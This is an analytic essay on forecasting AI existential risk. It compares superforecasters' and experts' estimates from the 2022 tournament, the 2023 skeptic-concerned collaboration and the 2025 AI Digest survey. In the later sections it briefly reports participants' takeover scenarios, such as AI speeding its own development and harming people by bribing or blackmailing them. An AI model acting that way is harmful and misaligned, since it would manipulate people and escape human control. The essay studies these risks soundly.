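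This calculation is rough because only five AI experts answered the Bostrom question, and multiplying medians is less reliable than multiplying one person's probabilities. It also works less well for extinction, where dividing the ratios leaves a 22-fold difference for 2030 and about a 7-fold difference for 2100. Some of that difference may arise because it is hard to choose between probabilities such as 0.0001% and 0.001%.

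By contrast, the ratio for the economic growth question is ninefold, larger than the ratio for catastrophe by 2100. Karger's explanation is that people may agree about what AI will be able to do but disagree about whether society will absorb it gradually and under regulation, or fast enough to cause explosive growth. This resembles Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between capability and deployment.

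The growth figure is unreliable, however, partly because again only five AI experts answered. When the Institute put the same question to 23 AI experts in a survey after the tournament, their median was 5%, against 3% for superforecasters. The experts in that survey also gave a 15% chance of "transformative AI", defined as the same jump in world output, by 2070. An event can't be less likely by 2100 than by 2070, so some respondents must have responded to the name rather than the definition. The two groups were either far apart on growth or close to agreement, depending on the wording.

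Survey respondents also estimated the probability of AGI by 2070, with AGI defined as cheap AI that can fully replace human labor or an equally profound transformation. Superforecasters put it at 13% and AI experts at 20%. Superforecasters also thought there was about a 21% chance that Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists by 2050 and a 75% chance that he would by 2100, so many seem to have expected him to affirm it long before AI met the survey's definition.

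Superforecasters' technical forecasts implied faster AI progress than their direct answers did. Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" model estimates when the computing power to train transformative AI will become affordable. With superforecasters' forecasts of hardware prices and spending as inputs, the model gives about a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070. When asked directly, superforecasters put the chance at 3.8%. The definitions of transformative AI differ, but the size of the gap suggests that they doubted whether computing power would be enough, or whether the economic effects would follow.

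Comparing superforecasters with experts mixes beliefs about AI with everything else that separates the two groups. Karger's team also compared the third of participants who were most worried about AI with the third who were least worried. Their medians on the short-range questions were similar. This is evidence against the idea that worried people simply expect faster progress, though only for the next few years. (Both groups underestimated that progress, superforecasters more so, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.)

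Participants who did best at reciprocal scoring, which measures how well they predicted other participants' forecasts, gave lower risk estimates. In the top fifth, the median for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088% among 16 superforecasters and 0.24% among five AI experts. These low estimates deserve more weight if skill at reciprocal scoring correlates with accuracy about the distant future. But superforecasters scored higher because they were better at predicting one another. They were no better than experts at predicting experts, and they belong to a small community whose members have often discussed forecasts.

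### Risk on the assumption of AGI

The later survey included questions about extinction conditional on AGI, which the tournament did not. Hadshar compares respondents' answers with their own tournament forecasts, shown in the first row.

| Median probability of extinction | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2100, from AI, with no assumption | 0.225% | 2% | 8.9 |
| By 2100, given AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 |
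| By 2200, given AGI by 2070 | 3% | 7% | 2.3 |
| By 2100, given transformative AI by 2070 | 1% | 3% | 3 |
| By 2200, given transformative AI by 2070 | 3% | 5% | 1.7 |

Taken at face value, these numbers suggest that doubt about AGI lowered both groups' estimates. Assuming AGI by 2070 more than quadrupled the superforecasters' median and tripled the AI experts'. The experts had given AGI by 2070 only a 20% chance and were almost as doubtful as the superforecasters. Removing that doubt from both groups therefore narrows the ratio between their medians only from about 9 to 6. The gap in percentage points grows from about 1.8 to 5, as it did when Anna and Ben agreed on the milestone.

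Extending the deadline to 2200 has a larger effect on the ratio, because it triples the superforecasters' estimate but raises the experts' by only one percentage point. Perhaps superforecasters thought that any disaster would come long after AGI, while experts expected it to come soon after, if at all.

The fourfold increase is not a reliable measure of how much assuming AGI raised estimates, because the two questions were worded differently. The tournament asked about extinction caused by AI, but the survey asked respondents to assume AGI and then give the probability of "human extinction", without naming a cause. In the tournament, the superforecasters' median for extinction from all causes by 2100 was 1%, the same as their answer in the survey. If they took the survey question literally, the assumption of AGI may not have raised their estimate at all, though many probably had AI in mind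 because the question had just mentioned it. Survey respondents also were not paid for accuracy and did not discuss their answers, and some responded after the release of ChatGPT.

### People who give high or low estimates for everything

According to the Forecasting Research Institute, risk estimates were "highly correlated across topics". Participants who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for nuclear weapons and for pandemics. (Funders worried that discussing engineered pathogens could spread dangerous information, so the organizers asked about the risk from pathogens only in the survey afterward.)

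The nuclear experts' median probability of extinction from nuclear war by 2100 was 0.55%, and the superforecasters' was 0.074%. The ratio is 7.4, almost the same as the ratio of 7.9 for AI. Low estimates of AI risk are commonly explained by doubt that AI will become powerful, but that doubt is no obvious reason to give extinction from nuclear war a lower probability. If superforecasters give extinction about a seventh of the probability that specialists do, whatever the cause, then beliefs about AI capability explain hardly any of the AI gap.

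That is the strongest case one can make from these medians, and it may be too strong. There were only about ten nuclear experts, and two gaps can be the same size for different reasons. Superforecasters also didn't give lower probabilities for every risk, since both groups put extinction from natural causes such as asteroids at about 0.004%. People can look up how often large asteroids have hit the Earth, so a general outlook had less room to influence the answer.

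Karger offers several readings of the correlation. People may disagree about how well the world recovers from shocks, or some may be too pessimistic and others too optimistic. Beliefs about AI could also influence the other estimates. Someone who expects very capable AI may think it will help terrorists design pathogens or make nuclear war more likely. This belief would then raise all the estimates together, and the correlation would be compatible with the common explanation after all. One could test this by checking whether nuclear and pandemic estimates are still correlated among people with the same AI timeline.

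Answering habits could also contribute, since people comfortable with very small numbers may use them on every topic. An Institute employee commenting on the announcement expected question format to affect tournament participants less than it had affected the public, because most of the experts had already thought through their views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. The Institute had not tested this.

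The correlation supports Heninger's suspicion that something general influences people's answers about doom. If people with early AI timelines give high estimates of AI risk, researchers could control for their estimates of nuclear risk to see whether the link is specific to AI.

A general tendency can't explain how each person ranks the risks. Superforecasters did not dismiss the risk from AI. They put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 4% for nuclear war and 2.13% for AI, but they thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction. When asked how to divide an extra $10,000 or the time of 100 new researchers among the risks, both groups gave AI the largest share.

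### Arguments that changed few minds

Each team summarized the arguments its members had made. Hadshar finds that they disagreed mainly about whether sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time and whether it would have a plausible way to kill so many people. One team's reasoning largely matched the common explanation. It argued that only AGI could cause a catastrophe on this scale and that many experts doubted current methods could produce it. Other forecasters accepted that AI might be powerful but still argued for low estimates. Some said that killing everyone would be very difficult in practice because millions of people live in remote places and people would defend themselves. Others expected regulation to work or thought nobody would give AI control of critical systems.

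The team that made the argument about AGI attributed its disagreement over timelines to two ways of forecasting. Members who gave early dates extrapolated from the impressive models of the previous year or two, while those who gave late dates looked back over about 75 years of AI and its many failed predictions. A person who prefers the long view might also be wary of predictions of disaster, in which case their low risk estimate would come from that preference rather than from their late timeline.

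Superforecasters and AI experts still disagreed about the risk of extinction from AI after months of debate. In the first, private stage, the median forecast for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.5% among superforecasters and 6% among AI experts. By the end, the medians were 0.38% and 3%. The gap had shrunk from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but the experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters'. *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger, 2023) describes the convergence across the whole tournament as minimal.

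Even this change may not be due to persuasion. Karger notes that public attention to AI safety was growing at the time, which could have reassured the experts, and that the usual significance test assumes forecasts are independent, although teammates had been talking to each other. Dropouts also make the change harder to interpret, since 51% of the experts left before the end, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The organizers also collected too few early answers to the short-range questions to see how those forecasts changed, so the tournament can't show whether people who revised their expectations of AI progress also revised their risk estimates.

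The quality of the debate varied. Karger remembers an expert citing the risk estimates in a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, and a superforecaster replying that one philosopher's opinion was not evidence. One participant wrote under the announcement that comment threads were a poor fit for such complex questions, and that they had kept wanting to examine the disagreements properly on calls.

The blogger Scott Alexander objected that many participants had hardly encountered the arguments about extinction from AI, and that a couple of months of discussion, shared with a dozen other topics, was too little time to absorb them. He also wondered how many of the "AI experts" worked on something unrelated to the danger, such as robot arms. If he is right, some of the low estimates came from unfamiliarity with the case for danger, regardless of how capable people expected AI to become. The superforecasters'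 median fell slightly after they heard that case, which counts against his explanation, but if the discussion was shallow, it was not a fair test. The Forecasting Research Institute designed its 2023 study, in which 22 people concentrated on AI alone, partly to see whether the disagreement would persist after closer engagement.

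## Whether accuracy about AI progress favors one side's risk estimates

By September 2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament had known answers. On these, superforecasters had underestimated AI progress by more than the domain experts had. They had also given much lower estimates of AI risk. But when the Forecasting Research Institute compared individual participants, it found no relationship between accuracy on the resolved questions and estimates of any long-range risk, so the superforecasters' larger errors on AI progress are weak grounds for trusting their risk estimates less.

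If someone gave a low risk estimate because they wrongly expected slow AI progress, correcting that forecast should raise the estimate. In the identity from the first section, the correction changes P(A by T) but not P(C given A). Adopting the experts' view of AGI would have raised the tournament superforecasters' risk estimate for 2100 by less than half a percentage point.

The error might also reflect poor judgment about AI in general, which would cast doubt on P(C given A) as well. This larger claim assumes that people who forecast benchmark scores well are also better at judging whether humans can keep control of AI or recover from a disaster.

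### The tournament's first results

Three of the AI questions were about benchmarks for language models: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions from dozens of subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages). Another was about when AI would perform at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome.

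| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 2.5 |

Each ratio measures how strongly an outcome favors the experts' forecast over the superforecasters'. The four outcomes are far from independent, because the same general improvement in language models lies behind all of them. If they amount to a single piece of evidence, the combined ratio is only between 2 and 4. If they were independent, we could multiply the ratios and get about 65 to 1. Both figures favor the experts, but only on their forecasts of AI progress.

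On green technology, the experts expected faster change than the superforecasters and did worse. The experts' median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual price was $7.50. The experts also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the superforecasters expected 0.32 million and the actual amount was 0.01 million. A forecaster who assumed that the world changes slowly, as the Institute's 2023 skeptics tended to, would have been more accurate on hydrogen but less accurate on AI.

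The most accurate group of participants beat the least accurate by only 0.18 standard deviations across all 38 questions, roughly the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles. This difference could easily be chance. Members of the public did far worse, at about the 3rd percentile of tournament participants. But individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend.

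Metaculus, by contrast, found in an older analysis that its AI forecasts clearly beat naive baselines. Pooling may explain some of the difference, since the median of the tournament forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast.

### Why accuracy and risk estimates were unrelated

The Institute divided participants into quarters by accuracy and compared each quarter's median risk estimates for 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimates of each risk were all close to zero.

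This result is compatible with the experts' lead on AI, because the AI questions were a small part of the total. Under the squared penalty from the previous section, the superforecasters' average penalty on the four AI outcomes in the table would be about 0.82 and the experts' about 0.58. Averaged over all 38 questions, that lead is about 0.025 per question. The experts would lose it if they did worse by 0.028 on each of the other 34. This is only an illustration, and the Institute may weight questions differently in its own scores. Many of the other questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly, so anyone who forecast little change did well on them.

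Most errors on AI were also in the same direction. Both groups thought all four outcomes unlikely. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, participants agreed much more about near-term AI outcomes than about AI risk. The most and least worried thirds of participants gave similar short-range forecasts, so scoring those forecasts could hardly show that one side was right.

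A modest link may also produce an observed correlation near zero. Each participant answered only some of the short-range questions, which makes individual accuracy scores noisy. Suppose the true correlation between accuracy and risk estimates is 0.3, and the reliability is 0.2 for the accuracy score and 0.8 for the risk estimate. The earlier formula for public polls then gives an observed correlation of 0.3 × √(0.2 × 0.8), or 0.12. Even with usable scores from all 169 participants, the Institute could not distinguish a correlation below about 0.15 from zero.

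The correlations in the Institute's summary are based on accuracy across all subjects. Accuracy on AI alone would be a fairer test of the inference, since skill at forecasting hydrogen prices has little to do with AI. But so few AI questions have resolved that luck would affect each person's score even more.

More questions resolve in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%, so a yes would favor the experts by 9 to 1. A no would favor the superforecasters by only 0.99 / 0.91, or about 1.09 to 1. A question like this can therefore provide much stronger evidence that a forecaster was too cautious than that one was too bold.

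### The 2025 AI Digest survey

A survey by the website AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, can be used to compare the accuracy of people with different timelines. It received 421 responses between November 30, 2024 and January 20, 2025 (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*). Respondents forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025, gave the year by which they thought HLMI was 50% likely, and estimated the chance that its long-run impact would be extremely negative. In this survey, HLMI had to outperform human workers only at cognitive tasks, so it could arrive before machines could do physical work.

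Half of the respondents expected HLMI by 2030, and 90% expected it by 2040. Three-quarters gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the date comparable to 2030 was 2047, and only 38% of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more. This fits the idea that early timelines raise risk estimates, but the first survey's organizers found respondents mainly through social media, a newsletter and their own networks. People who follow AI safety closely may expect HLMI early and also think the risk is high, without either belief causing the other.

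Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, later compared the forecasts with what happened.

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Value given to respondents | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
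| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

Respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 scored about the same on the five benchmarks as those who expected it later. Their mean score was −0.014, and the later group's was 0.059. Individual scores ran from about −6 to 2. If the two groups were equally accurate, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 39% of the time.

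People with earlier timelines tended to forecast higher benchmark scores. In 2022, higher forecasts would have been more accurate, because nearly everyone guessed too low. In this survey, the median forecast was about right on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, too low on Cybench and OSWorld, and too high on SWE-bench Verified. Forecasting higher scores therefore improved accuracy on some questions and reduced it on others.

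The comparison also includes few people who expect HLMI much later or never. Since 90% of all respondents expected it by 2040, about four-fifths of the "later" group must have expected it in the decade after 2030. The two groups' equal scores are therefore little evidence about the accuracy of people who say 2100 or never.

A few individual results hint that people who expect AGI soon are no worse at forecasting AI progress. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* lists three of the project's staff, who are known for expecting AGI soon, at 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413. Staff could choose whether to share their names, so the list may make the group look more accurate than it is. All three did worst on a benchmark where they overestimated progress (RE-Bench for two of them, SWE-bench Verified for the third).

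When people answered also mattered, because OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open. The model's reported 24% on FrontierMath already exceeded earlier respondents' median forecast for the end of 2025. According to her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra, whose biological anchors model the previous section described, still finished third with forecasts she registered on December 13, before the announcement.

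The survey's questions about dangerous capabilities are more relevant to catastrophic misuse than its benchmark questions about skills such as mathematics. Respondents gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from medium to high, and Epoch AI counts this as having happened. Many respondents had argued that models would struggle to develop truly new threats. They also did not expect models to give non-experts meaningful help in creating weapons of these kinds, and they were wrong about this. However, this is only one question, and it concerned a risk rating rather than actual harm.

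The same people gave timelines and risk estimates, so their answers should show whether the two are linked. Binksmith and colleagues plotted the correlations among all the questions and note that most of the indicators are positively correlated, but their commentary doesn't give the correlation between timelines and risk. It can't be inferred from the general pattern. Timelines are measured in years, so the correlation would be negative if people who expect HLMI sooner also see more danger.

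### Agreeing about benchmarks and disagreeing about timelines

A person can expect AI to master every current test and still think HLMI is decades away. Epoch AI illustrates this by contrasting Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027* whose median date for AGI was around 2031, with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize who has argued for timelines of several decades. A crucial difference between them is how much they think benchmark progress indicates progress toward HLMI.

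Suppose both men had forecast 80% on SWE-bench Verified for the end of 2025. They would have received the same excellent score. If one thought a system with this ability was six years from HLMI and the other thought it was thirty years away, the result would give neither any reason to change his mind.

Erdil's other forecasts show how wide such a gap can be. In *AI Timelines*, a discussion from when Kokotajlo still worked at OpenAI, he, Cotra and Erdil estimated how long it would be until AI could automate 99% of the jobs then done fully remotely. Kokotajlo's median was 4 years, Cotra's was 13 and Erdil's was 40. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* puts Erdil's median date for US economic growth above 5% a year at around 2055 to 2060.

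Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with the *AI 2027* group in a similar way. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, both sides accept that a system could solve benchmark software problems better than any human and still be unable to replace software engineers. They disagree about the size of the gap between benchmark scores and usefulness. Lifland, Kokotajlo and their colleague Thomas Larsen consider some benchmarks, including RE-Bench, important evidence of how soon AI will automate AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor expect humans to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years.

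Forecasts of real-world effects should separate these views better than benchmark forecasts can. The AI Digest results on such effects are mixed. Revenue was nearly twice the median forecast, and only 58% of respondents' 80% confidence intervals contained the true figure. Many had extrapolated growth of two to three times a year, but the three companies' combined revenue grew about 4.8-fold. Revenue is an imperfect measure of AI's usefulness to the economy, because companies may pay a great deal for AI before reorganizing any work around it. Public concern, however, rose far less than respondents expected.

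### Who underestimated progress

The machine learning professor Jacob Steinhardt ran forecasting contests on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks between 2021 and 2023, and forecasters underestimated progress there too. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, superforecasters from the company Hypermind made the largest errors and were still too low in the second year, when machine learning researchers had improved. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) instead reports that experts underpredicted by even more than the forecasters. The two accounts may refer to different experts or years, so the contests are weak evidence for ranking the groups by accuracy.

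Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, reviewed the following period in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most over the previous 18 months, and that AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were the main group to overestimate progress, though only slightly. Developments they expected within six months tended to take between six and 18 months.

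Todd reports that he underestimated AI progress himself. In August 2025 he forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The score reached 40% by the end of 2025, which agrees with Epoch AI's figure, and 94% by September 2026. He had forecast 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, for the end of 2026, and AI reached 53% a year early. He attributes these errors partly to being unsure whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue and often choosing a number halfway between the old trend and the new one.

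The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. Todd cites a December 2024 AI Impacts survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median estimate for when AI would solve an open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by December 2027.

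Some cautious forecasts were right. Most forecasters expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and Todd agrees that none has appeared. Someone who thinks society absorbs technology slowly could count this as a success, and could say they had never ruled out the kind of progress seen in mathematics.

Todd's ranking somewhat supports the inference against low risk estimates, because superforecasters were among those who expected the slowest AI progress and gave the lowest estimates of risk. But a group's forecasts can be accurate for reasons that have little to do with judgment. Company leaders see unreleased models and have a financial interest in promising rapid progress. Either could have brought their forecasts close to the truth without making them better at estimating the chance of catastrophe.

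A group's past errors may also be a poor guide to what it believes now. By spring 2026, superforecasters in the Institute's continuing panel expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks two years sooner than the experts expected. Adjusting the superforecasters' current risk estimates upward because of their 2022 forecasts may therefore correct for a belief they have already abandoned.

### Whether anyone can check a risk estimate

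Narayanan and Kapoor would object to judging which side's probabilities deserve more credit. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argued that such numbers make speculation look like measurement. They accept that waiting for firm evidence of an existential risk may mean waiting too long, but they argue that governments must choose which dangers to act on and do not spend much effort on some, such as alien invasion.

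Their objection covers forecasts of long-run, unique or rare events in systems that are not purely physical. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path from known laws and check the method on thousands of other asteroids, but forecasters of AI catastrophe have no comparable laws or past cases.

Years without an AI catastrophe would provide little evidence about whose risk estimates are better. In the tournament, superforecasters gave an AI catastrophe by 2030 a 0.01% chance and AI experts gave it 0.35%. If none happens by then, the evidence will favor the superforecasters by 0.9999 / 0.9965, or about 1.003 to 1. Even a century without one would favor their 2.13% estimate over the experts' 12% by only 1.11 to 1. Short-range questions might serve as a substitute, but Karger and colleagues warned before the tournament that good proxies for long-run outcomes are elusive, and none has emerged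 from the accuracy scores.

Hickman (2024), who worked at the forecasting platform Metaculus, argues in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that probabilities for such events can still help policymakers, alongside scenarios and other tools. One benefit is accountability, since anyone can track who consistently predicts AI progress well. For example, the scoring in this section exposed an error that vague statements such as "progress will be slow" could have concealed. But such a track record helps a government choose between extinction risk estimates of 0.4% and 3% only if skill at predicting AI progress carries over to predicting extinction.

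The host of the podcast Doom Debates replied differently in *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), accusing Narayanan and Kapoor of misunderstanding Bayesian reasoning. A Bayesian can state a degree of confidence without any record of similar events. This is a good defense of stating a probability at all, but it gives a policymaker no reason to prefer one person's estimate to another's when the two differ by a factor of ten or a hundred.

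If nobody can estimate the risk well, a confident 0.1% is no better founded than a confident 20%, and neither can justify the claim that precautions are unnecessary. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore a stronger reason not to rely on any particular number than to think the danger is small.

Researchers have begun to use AI to produce more of these probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced a dashboard on which several leading language models continually forecast catastrophic events. The Institute justifies the dashboard by the models' accuracy, which approaches that of superforecasters. Alexander (2026) goes further in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writing that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions. He thinks researchers have yet to learn how quickly that success declines on other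 kinds of questions, and he lists conditional forecasts first among these.

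## The 2023 adversarial collaboration between skeptical and concerned forecasters

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute followed up the 2022 tournament by having 22 people spend eight weeks on AI alone. Half considered an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 very unlikely, and the other half considered it a serious possibility. The two groups disagreed almost as much at the end as at the start, although both thought powerful AI would probably exist by 2100.

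In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the study as an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree try to state each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. The team published a peer-reviewed version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, in the journal Risk Analysis in 2025.

### Participants and procedure

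The 11 skeptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts, all of whom had given extinction from AI by 2100 less than a 1% chance in the tournament. The organizers picked people who had explained their forecasts well and worked well with others. For the concerned group, the organizers wanted people likely to give existential catastrophe more than a 10% chance. They began with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study, then searched more widely among AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew about AI. Several of the 11 they chose had strong public records on short-range forecasts.

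The collaboration defined existential catastrophe strictly, as either human extinction or a collapse in which the world's annual output stayed below $1 trillion, or its population below 1 million, for at least a million years.

The skeptics prepared by reading essays on AI by Holden Karnofsky and other material that Open Philanthropy staff recommended. Participants then debated on an online forum, and every two weeks each of them had a video call with a member of the other group. Moderators led about 35 of these calls and asked participants to summarize each other's views and look for cruxes. Most skeptics also attended question sessions with AI risk experts from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. The median skeptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31.

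### How far the estimates moved

| Probability of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Median | Mean | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics, start | 0.10% | 0.54% | 0.0000001% to 3% |
| Skeptics, end | 0.12% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned, start | 25% | 28.4% | 4% to 65% |
| Concerned, end | 20% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

As a group, the skeptics hardly changed their estimates. Five raised them, four lowered them, and one more estimate rose only because the first forecast contained a typing error. In the concerned group, six people lowered their estimates and nobody raised theirs.

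Most of the change in the concerned group's estimates can't be credited to the skeptics' arguments. GPT-4 had come out shortly before the project began, and regulators and the public were starting to react. Three of the six who lowered their estimates gave the policy response as their reason, including one who went from 60% to 30%. A fourth had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arrived, and a fifth had come to think it more likely that AI would take over without causing an existential catastrophe. The sixth gave no reason.

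At the end, the organizers asked everyone for the best three arguments on each side. Rosenberg and colleagues found that each group's summary of the other's case mostly matched that group's own version, and they doubt that misunderstanding is the main cause of the disagreement. However, a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement noticed that the skeptics' summary left out the concerned group's first argument, that humanity will survive only if many things go right, some of them unlikely.

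Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that he saw no evidence that 1,000 hours of work would have brought agreement. That is reasonable, but eight weeks is a short time to give up a worldview, and the study can't show what would happen over several years.

### Agreement about powerful AI

AI counted as powerful if more than 60% of a standing panel of US economists judged that it had passed the 95% threshold given in the first section. The skeptics' median probability of powerful AI by 2100 was 90%, and the concerned group's was 88%.

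If an existential catastrophe from AI requires powerful AI, the second term in the identity from the first section is zero. Dividing each group's final risk estimate by its probability of powerful AI then gives the risk it implies once powerful AI exists:

skeptics: 0.12% / 0.90 = 0.13%

concerned: 20% / 0.88 = 23%

Doubt about whether powerful AI will arrive this century explains almost none of the gap between the two groups' risk estimates. A typical skeptic who became certain that powerful AI would arrive by 2100 would raise their estimate only from 0.12% to 0.13%. The concerned group's estimate is about 167 times the skeptics', and it would be about 170 times as high if both groups were certain of that arrival.

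Dividing the median chance of catastrophe by the median chance of powerful AI can give a misleading conditional risk, because the two medians may come from different people. Suppose three people put the chance of powerful AI at 10%, 90% and 95%, and the chance of catastrophe at 0.12%, 0.01% and 2%, respectively. Dividing the medians gives 0.13%. But the three people's own conditional risks are 1.2%, 0.01% and 2.1%, so the median conditional risk is 1.2%, nine times as high.

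Comparing the groups' ranges avoids this problem. With 11 skeptics, a median of 90% means at least six gave powerful AI a chance of 90% or more. No skeptic's final estimate of existential catastrophe was above 2%, so for those six the risk given powerful AI was no more than 2% / 0.9, or 2.2%. The lowest final estimate in the concerned group was 2.4%, and dividing that by the probability of powerful AI cannot lower it. So if all 11 skeptics answered both questions, at least six of them thought powerful AI was less dangerous than anyone in the concerned group did.

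Dropping the other assumption, that catastrophe requires powerful AI, would still leave the two groups far apart. The concerned group gave a 12% chance that powerful AI would not arrive by 2100. Even if weaker AI were certain to cause a catastrophe in that case, this would account for only 12 percentage points of the group's 20% risk estimate. Dividing the remaining 8 points by the 88% chance of powerful AI would imply a 9% risk given powerful AI, nearly 70 times the skeptics' figure.

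The recruitment method makes the agreement more informative. The organizers looked for people with very high or very low estimates of AI risk, and choosing from both ends of a scale usually exaggerates differences in anything related to it. If doubt about powerful AI were a main reason for low risk estimates, the skeptics should have been much more doubtful than the concerned group, but they were slightly less doubtful. However, the organizers also wanted skeptics who could explain their forecasts well, which may have excluded people who dismiss AI altogether. The result is therefore weak evidence about people who think powerful AI will never arrive.

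### From powerful AI to AI that displaces humans

Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the two groups may have meant different things when they agreed about powerful AI. Many skeptics thought that AI could meet the definition and still lack abilities it would need to threaten humanity. The remaining 5% of domains might include a long tail of important tasks that only humans could do, as they thought had happened with self-driving cars. Physical skill might also come much later than cognitive skill, a version of Moravec's paradox, the observation that reasoning is often easier for computers than the perception and movement that people manage without effort. Two skeptics expected limited gains from training on text and said they would revise their views if AI could learn from sensory data as humans do.

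The concerned group expected a much shorter gap between powerful AI and AI far beyond humans than the skeptics did. They argued that once AI could do AI research, it would speed up its own development. They also thought AI could do great harm without robots, by working through computer systems or bribing and blackmailing people.

The organizers asked participants for the year, if any, by which they expected AI to have displaced humans as the main force that determines the future. To qualify, AI would need at least as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. The median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the skeptics. Three of the 11 skeptics answered "never".

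These dates could account for much of the disagreement about risk by 2100, because the skeptics' median date for displacement falls long after that deadline. How much they account for depends on how likely the skeptics thought displacement was before 2100, which a median date alone doesn't show. In a simple illustration where displacement has the same chance of happening each year until it does, a median of 2450 implies about a 12% chance of it by 2100, and a median of 2045 implies about 91%. If catastrophe requires displacement, the implied risks given displacement by 2100 are about 1% for the skeptics and 22% for the concerned group. The ratio between the groups' estimates then falls from 167 to a little over 20.

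The skeptics may instead have thought that displacement was nearly impossible this century and would become likely only much later. If they gave it a 0.5% chance by 2100, their implied risk given displacement would be 24%, about the same as the concerned group's. The common explanation would then be right, if "capability" means dominance over humans and not just better performance at most cognitive work.

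But the displacement question doesn't measure capability alone. AI could become far more able than people and still not displace them, if people kept control of it or chose not to use it. Some skeptics expected humans and AI to merge gradually, in a way that wouldn't clearly count as displacement. Others expected AI to remain a tool with effects comparable to those of the internet. Someone could give a late date for any of these reasons without doubting that AI will be extremely capable. (Some participants also pointed out that displacement need not be a bad outcome.)

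Deployment was another source of delay. The skeptics' median probability that powerful AI would exist by 2100 without wide deployment was 20.4%, compared with 4% for the concerned group. Cost or a coordinated decision to hold it back might prevent wide deployment. This difference can't explain much of the gap in risk estimates. Subtracting these figures from the probabilities of powerful AI leaves roughly a 70% chance of widely deployed powerful AI for the skeptics and 84% for the concerned group. When each group's risk estimate is divided by that chance, the concerned group's result is still nearly 140 times the skeptics'.

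The groups disagreed much more about economic effects. The concerned group's median chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year by 2070 was 43%, and the skeptics' was 2%. The skeptics' highest forecast was 11.2% and the concerned group's lowest was 15%, so the two ranges did not overlap. A skeptic could therefore expect AI to outperform people at nearly all cognitive work by 2100 while doubting that it would transform the economy by 2070. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that the pace of AI's effects depends on how quickly it is deployed. The growth forecast is an imperfect guide to fear of catastrophe, because participants in both groups disagreed about whether such growth would be a sign of danger or of people having learned to control powerful AI.

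### A longer deadline and a wider set of outcomes

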